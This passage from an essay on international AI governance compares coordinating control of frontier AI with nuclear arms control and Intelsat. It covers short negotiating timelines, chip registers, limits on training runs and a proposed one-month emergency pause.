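Negotiators would have less time than Bernard Baruch had when he proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but its average lead over China in AI is about seven months. Even though the members of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, were allies, they took two years to reach their first agreement after Congress authorised the project.

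Zaidi and Dafoe list more reasons why AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop it, businesses everywhere use it, and the public hasn't seen what it could do in a disaster like Hiroshima. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from building more, but there is no obvious level at which a country has enough AI. They also think today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests are less directly opposed. That could make a bargain easier if leaders begin talking before a candidate model appears.

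Signore Galilei suggests that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The nuclear record gives this some support. The weaker measures after 1957 didn't prevent proliferation, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. For AI, governments could start with a register of chips and limits on the largest training runs, and postpone a joint project until they trust each other more.

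Governments and AI developers might not have time to join forces gradually. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan for an emergency convention, in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI passed agreed thresholds. Other countries would help draft treaties during that month. Negotiators would struggle to finish a joint project's rules on voting, control of model weights and withdrawal in that time unless they had settled most of them beforehand.
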